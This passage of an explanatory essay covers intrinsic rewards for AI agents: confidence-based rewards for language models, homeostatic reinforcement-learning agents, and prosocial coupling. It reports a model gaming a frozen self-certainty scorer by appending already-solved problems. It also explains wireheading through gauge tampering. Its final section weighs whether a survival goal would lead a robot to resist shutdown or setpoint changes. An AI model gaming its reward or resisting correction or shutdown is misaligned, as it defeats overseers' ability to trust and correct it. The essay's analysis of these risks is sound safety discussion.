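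| Reward | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Writing code | Predicting what code will output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Matching the correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Matching the model's most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding the model's confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers on mathematics, and better on code, which the model had not practised. But some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. An even smaller model went from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on school mathematics. Before training, it had responded to chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense, so it probably learned to answer in the expected way rather than to do arithmetic.

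Zhao and colleagues also found that the model could exploit the reward. When a fixed copy of the original model did the scoring, the trained model learned to raise its score by adding a problem it had already solved to the end of its answer, and its accuracy collapsed after about 100 updates. This didn't happen when they updated the scorer along with the model, so they concluded that an up-to-date scorer is harder to exploit.

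Later work suggests that this conclusion was too optimistic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three confidence rewards in *No Free Lunch*. Most models improved for about 20 updates and then got worse, some ending below where they started, though one model already specialized in mathematics kept improving. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little. Words such as "but" and "wait" also became rarer during training. The models may have been losing the habit of reconsidering, which would make them sound surer and catch fewer of their own mistakes. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report runs with Intuitor in which two models' self-certainty rose while their accuracy fell to zero.

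### Why confidence stops working

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all such rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to believe. The mathematics is simplest for the reward that checks an answer against the model's most common one. If β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, the best policy for that reward changes the odds of the common answer as follows:

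new odds = old odds × exp(1/β)

Suppose β is 1 and the model gives one answer 60 percent of the time. One full update raises that to 80 percent, a second to 92 and a third to 97. Real training moves only part of the way each time. The formula doesn't include correctness, so a wrong answer that starts at 60 percent becomes just as common as a right one would.

To check this, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. In only three did training change whether the answer was correct. Even training on problems where the model mostly reinforced wrong answers helped it solve two other problems it had been getting wrong. How well confidence works as a guide evidently varies from problem to problem.

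Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates. They found the method safer for brief training on small sets of problems. For longer training, they prefer outside checks, such as running a program or verifying a proof.

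Lu and colleagues tried to make the internal signal more reliable. Their method ranks the points in each answer from most to least certain and compares answers at several levels of that ranking. An answer gets a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. On 12 tests, one model averaged 39.2 percent at the end of training, compared with 34.5 percent for the best version that Intuitor produced and 36.1 percent for training on correct answers. But the reward still comes entirely from the model's own probabilities, so the method may only delay the decline.

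Schmidhuber's reward goes to an agent for getting better at predicting data it has already recorded, so the agent earns nothing for staying sure. A model rewarded for confidence, by contrast, produces the text it is confident about, so it can earn more by becoming more predictable. This is a version of the dark-room problem in which the agent creates predictable surroundings instead of finding them.

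### Agents with needs

Another approach is to give an agent internal variables and reward it for bringing them closer to their setpoints, as in the drive formula. In early versions of that theory, the body changed only when the agent acted, so an agent that reached its setpoints could stop acting for good. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a body that uses up its resources even when the agent does nothing.

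In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) tested such an agent in a simulated square with two hidden resources. The agent's internal levels of these resources had setpoints of 1 and 2. It could walk, run, eat and sleep, and too much activity left it unable to run, then unable to walk. It had access to how far each level was from its setpoint, but it had to learn how its body worked and where the resources were. At first it wandered while both levels fell below zero. By about 8,000 steps it was keeping one level near its setpoint and bringing the other closer, and it eventually learned to walk directly between the two resources.

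The researchers chose the agent's needs and left it to learn how to meet them. They acknowledge that learning becomes harder as the number of internal variables grows, and that suitable functions for more abstract needs would be difficult to write.

The form of the reward also matters in practice. Rewarding relief and penalizing need lead to the same best policy in theory, but an agent can learn that policy more easily from one reward than from another. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared reward definitions for simulated agents, and the one based on the change in drive performed best.

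### Making one agent's need matter to another

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked whether agents with needs would help each other. In their simplest simulation, one agent, the Possessor, has food that the other, the Partner, can't reach. At each step, the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy has a 10 percent chance of becoming low at each step. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

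The researchers varied what the Possessor could observe and whether the Partner's need counted as part of its own. When it did, the Possessor's drive was

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

An agent's drive was 0.05 when its energy was high and 3.0 when its energy was low. If both agents have low energy, eating reduces the Possessor's total drive by about 2.9 and passing food reduces it by about 1.5, so the Possessor does better to eat first. If only the Partner has low energy, passing food is the only way to reduce the total.

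| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy? | Shares the Partner's need? | Learned to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | No |
| Affective | No | Yes | Yes, by passing food very often |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes, more often when the Partner's energy was low |

The pattern was similar when the Possessor had to carry food to a trapped Partner, and when both agents could move. In the last setting, an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until the other fed it. Agents with coupled needs learned to fetch food for an immobile partner.

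The Possessor had little selfish reason to keep the Partner alive, even though a starving Partner ended the run for both. A well-fed agent that gets its reward from reducing its drive has almost nothing to lose when a run ends. Without coupling, eating was always best for the Possessor's own drive, as Yoshida and Man point out, so its selfishness is no surprise. The cognitive condition is more useful because it shows that accurate information about another agent's need doesn't by itself create a motive to help.

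Real animals can't read each other's energy levels directly, so in a further experiment each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same method to the Partner. With the food some distance away, pairs survived for an average of 2,147 steps in the affective condition and up to 2,812 in the full one, but only about 350 in the cognitive condition. Pairs with coupled needs survived for over 1,100 steps even when the Possessor's method for reading expressions was random and never improved. Yoshida and Man suspect this happened because energy varied continuously in that simulation, but they don't have a full explanation.

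### A body that can fail

The agents in these simulations have little at stake. Antonio Damasio, who proposed somatic markers, and Kingson Man want to build robots with something at stake. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent should have a "meta-goal of self-preservation", as living things do. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they propose building a robot that can sense threats to its own existence, which would then have to develop something like feelings to guide it away from them.

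Yoshida and Man call a body vulnerable if its condition affects the agent's ability to look after it. A robot vacuum cleaner may clean normally until its battery runs out, whereas a vulnerable robot would slow down as its battery ran low, making the charger harder to reach. By this definition, the agents in their two-agent mobile simulation had vulnerable bodies, because low energy stopped them from moving, but the agents in the simple food-sharing simulation did not.

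A later paper, *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023), describes how to build such agents in more general terms. It gives internal states three properties. They change according to their own rules and interact with the outside only through a boundary, as body temperature does through the skin. They are more stable than the surroundings, and they are the source of the agent's primary reward.

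Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes tests for whether a machine really has interoception. It should estimate its own condition accurately and keep that condition within bounds when something disturbs it. It should also track its own uncertainty well enough to adjust how it learns or explores, and change its subgoals when its internal state requires it. A battery gauge that has no effect on a robot's decisions would not count. Candia-Rivera suggests combining the robot's needs with its work like this:

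reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

Here the internal cost measures how far the robot's variables are outside their safe ranges, and λ sets how much weight that cost gets. Candia-Rivera hopes this will stop task success from making up for serious internal damage, but subtracting the cost does not guarantee that. If a delivery brings a reward of 10, overheating adds 6 to the internal cost and λ is 1, the robot still gains 4 by overheating to make the delivery. The designer would need a cost that rises without limit near the danger point, or a rule that forbids crossing it.

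Only parts of these proposals have been built. Simulated agents can learn to regulate a few variables, and some have bodies that stop working when neglected. *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) describes a robot that could move between two lamps and kept its charge and temperature within limits while doing another task. Lee and colleagues offer a framework rather than a finished machine, as does Candia-Rivera, and Man and Damasio's feeling machine is still a proposal.

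### The enactive argument

Enactivists hold that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves going. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who applied this idea to robots in a 2003 paper, "Organismically-inspired robotics", has argued with colleagues that a designer's setpoint remains an outside value even after someone installs it in a machine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

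1. Something is good or bad for a system itself only if it affects whether the system continues to exist.
2. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding and repairing itself, so its needs follow from what it is.
3. A robot's existence does not normally depend on whether it meets its setpoints.
4. So meeting them is good for the designer's purposes, but not for the robot.

Laurencon and colleagues' agent illustrates the third step. It kept exploring after its resource levels fell below zero. If someone reversed the sign of its drive function, it would learn to avoid its resources as effectively as it had learned to seek them and keep running, whereas a mouse with a reversed hunger signal would starve.

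The argument departs from an older tradition that many engineers follow. Lee and colleagues recount that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby defined survival as keeping certain "essential variables" within bounds, and deliberately left out what the system was made of. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela later extended Ashby's view with the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production. Enactivists hold that a thermostat can keep a variable within bounds but doesn't produce itself.

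Engineers can reply that an internal variable should be judged by how it works, not by where it came from. Evolution gave the mouse its setpoints, so an outside origin can't disqualify the robot's. Candia-Rivera grants that the objectives of embodied AI are "externally imposed by design", and uses "meaning" only for the way internal states, surroundings and actions fit together. That limited sense is enough for an engineer who wants a robot to manage its own battery.

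The reply about origins is good, but it doesn't answer the third step. Enactivists care that failure destroys the mouse, regardless of who or what set its needs. Their argument is therefore strong against simulated agents with arbitrary setpoints and weaker against robots with vulnerable bodies. Such a robot still doesn't rebuild itself, and its owner can replace the battery and restart it with the same memories. But a robot that had to find its own spare parts, and that nobody could restore, would be harder to dismiss. Enactivists might then have to say how much self-repair is enough.

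The dispute also matters in practice. Suppose a robot has a setpoint of 100 percent charge, and its owner fits a new kind of battery that wears out quickly above 80 percent. The robot will keep charging to 100 percent, shortening its own life. Internal rewards help an agent adapt to changes in its needs that the designer anticipated, such as running low on one resource instead of another. If the setpoint itself becomes wrong, they don't help unless something else in the agent can revise it.

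### False readings

A regulated agent responds to the reading of an internal sensor, not to the condition the sensor is supposed to measure. A robot whose battery gauge sticks at "full" will let itself run flat. The problem is worse if the agent can alter its own gauge, because changing the reading can bring more reward than charging. Suppose the agent's drive is the square of its shortfall from a setpoint of 10, and its reward is the reduction in drive. If its charge is 2, charging by one unit lowers the drive from 64 to 49, a reward of 15. Resetting the gauge to 10 immediately lowers the drive to 0, a reward of 64.

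This is wireheading. Moving the reward inside the agent doesn't prevent it, and may even make the sensor easier to reach. A vulnerable body adds a penalty for wireheading, because a robot with a false gauge will eventually stop working. But if the agent judges its plans by the readings it expects, it won't foresee this problem when the gauge is fixed at "full". The agent would need a second source of information, such as the speed of its motors, and a reason to trust that source over the gauge.

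Coupled agents have a similar weakness. In Yoshida and Man's experiment with expressions, the Possessor's reward depended on how it read the Partner's display. A Partner that could exaggerate its distress might get more food than it needed, and a Possessor that could change the display might do that instead of sharing food.

### Self-preservation and shutdown

A robot that values its own survival has a reason to avoid being switched off. Man and Damasio's meta-goal of survival could therefore conflict with human control, because people may need to switch the robot off or change its goals to correct a mistake they have made. But regulating internal variables does not automatically give a robot a motive to avoid shutdown.

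Suppose an agent's only reward is a fall in drive, and shutdown simply ends its rewards. At its setpoint its drive is zero, so the most it can earn by staying on is 0, and it loses nothing if someone switches it off. If it is hungry, with a drive of 6 and food nearby, it loses at most 6. Suppose instead that it earns 1 for every step it survives, with a discount factor of 0.99. It then loses 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 if it is shut down, however well fed it is, and it would give up a lot of task reward to prevent that. A designer who wants a robot to keep itself charged therefore has good reason to reward it for charging rather than for surviving.

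This doesn't remove the conflict entirely. A robot that expected to wake up with an empty battery would have a reason to avoid a temporary shutdown. A robot might also resist having its setpoints changed. Laurencon and colleagues' agent chooses actions by estimating its future drive with its present drive function. If a more capable agent planned in the same way and expected its owner to lower its setpoint from 10 to 5, it would count every later day at 5 as a serious shortage. The simulated agents are far too simple to form such a plan, so the experiments provide no evidence either way.

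Whether these machines could suffer is a separate question. Candia-Rivera explicitly does not claim that interoceptive machines would have experiences. A large drive alone is not evidence of suffering, since a drive can be a single number in a short program. But Man and Damasio hope to produce an "artificial equivalent of feeling". If they produced states that were "felt" in the strong sense, a robot left with a failing battery might feel bad, and its owner would have a reason to recharge it even if it had no work to do.
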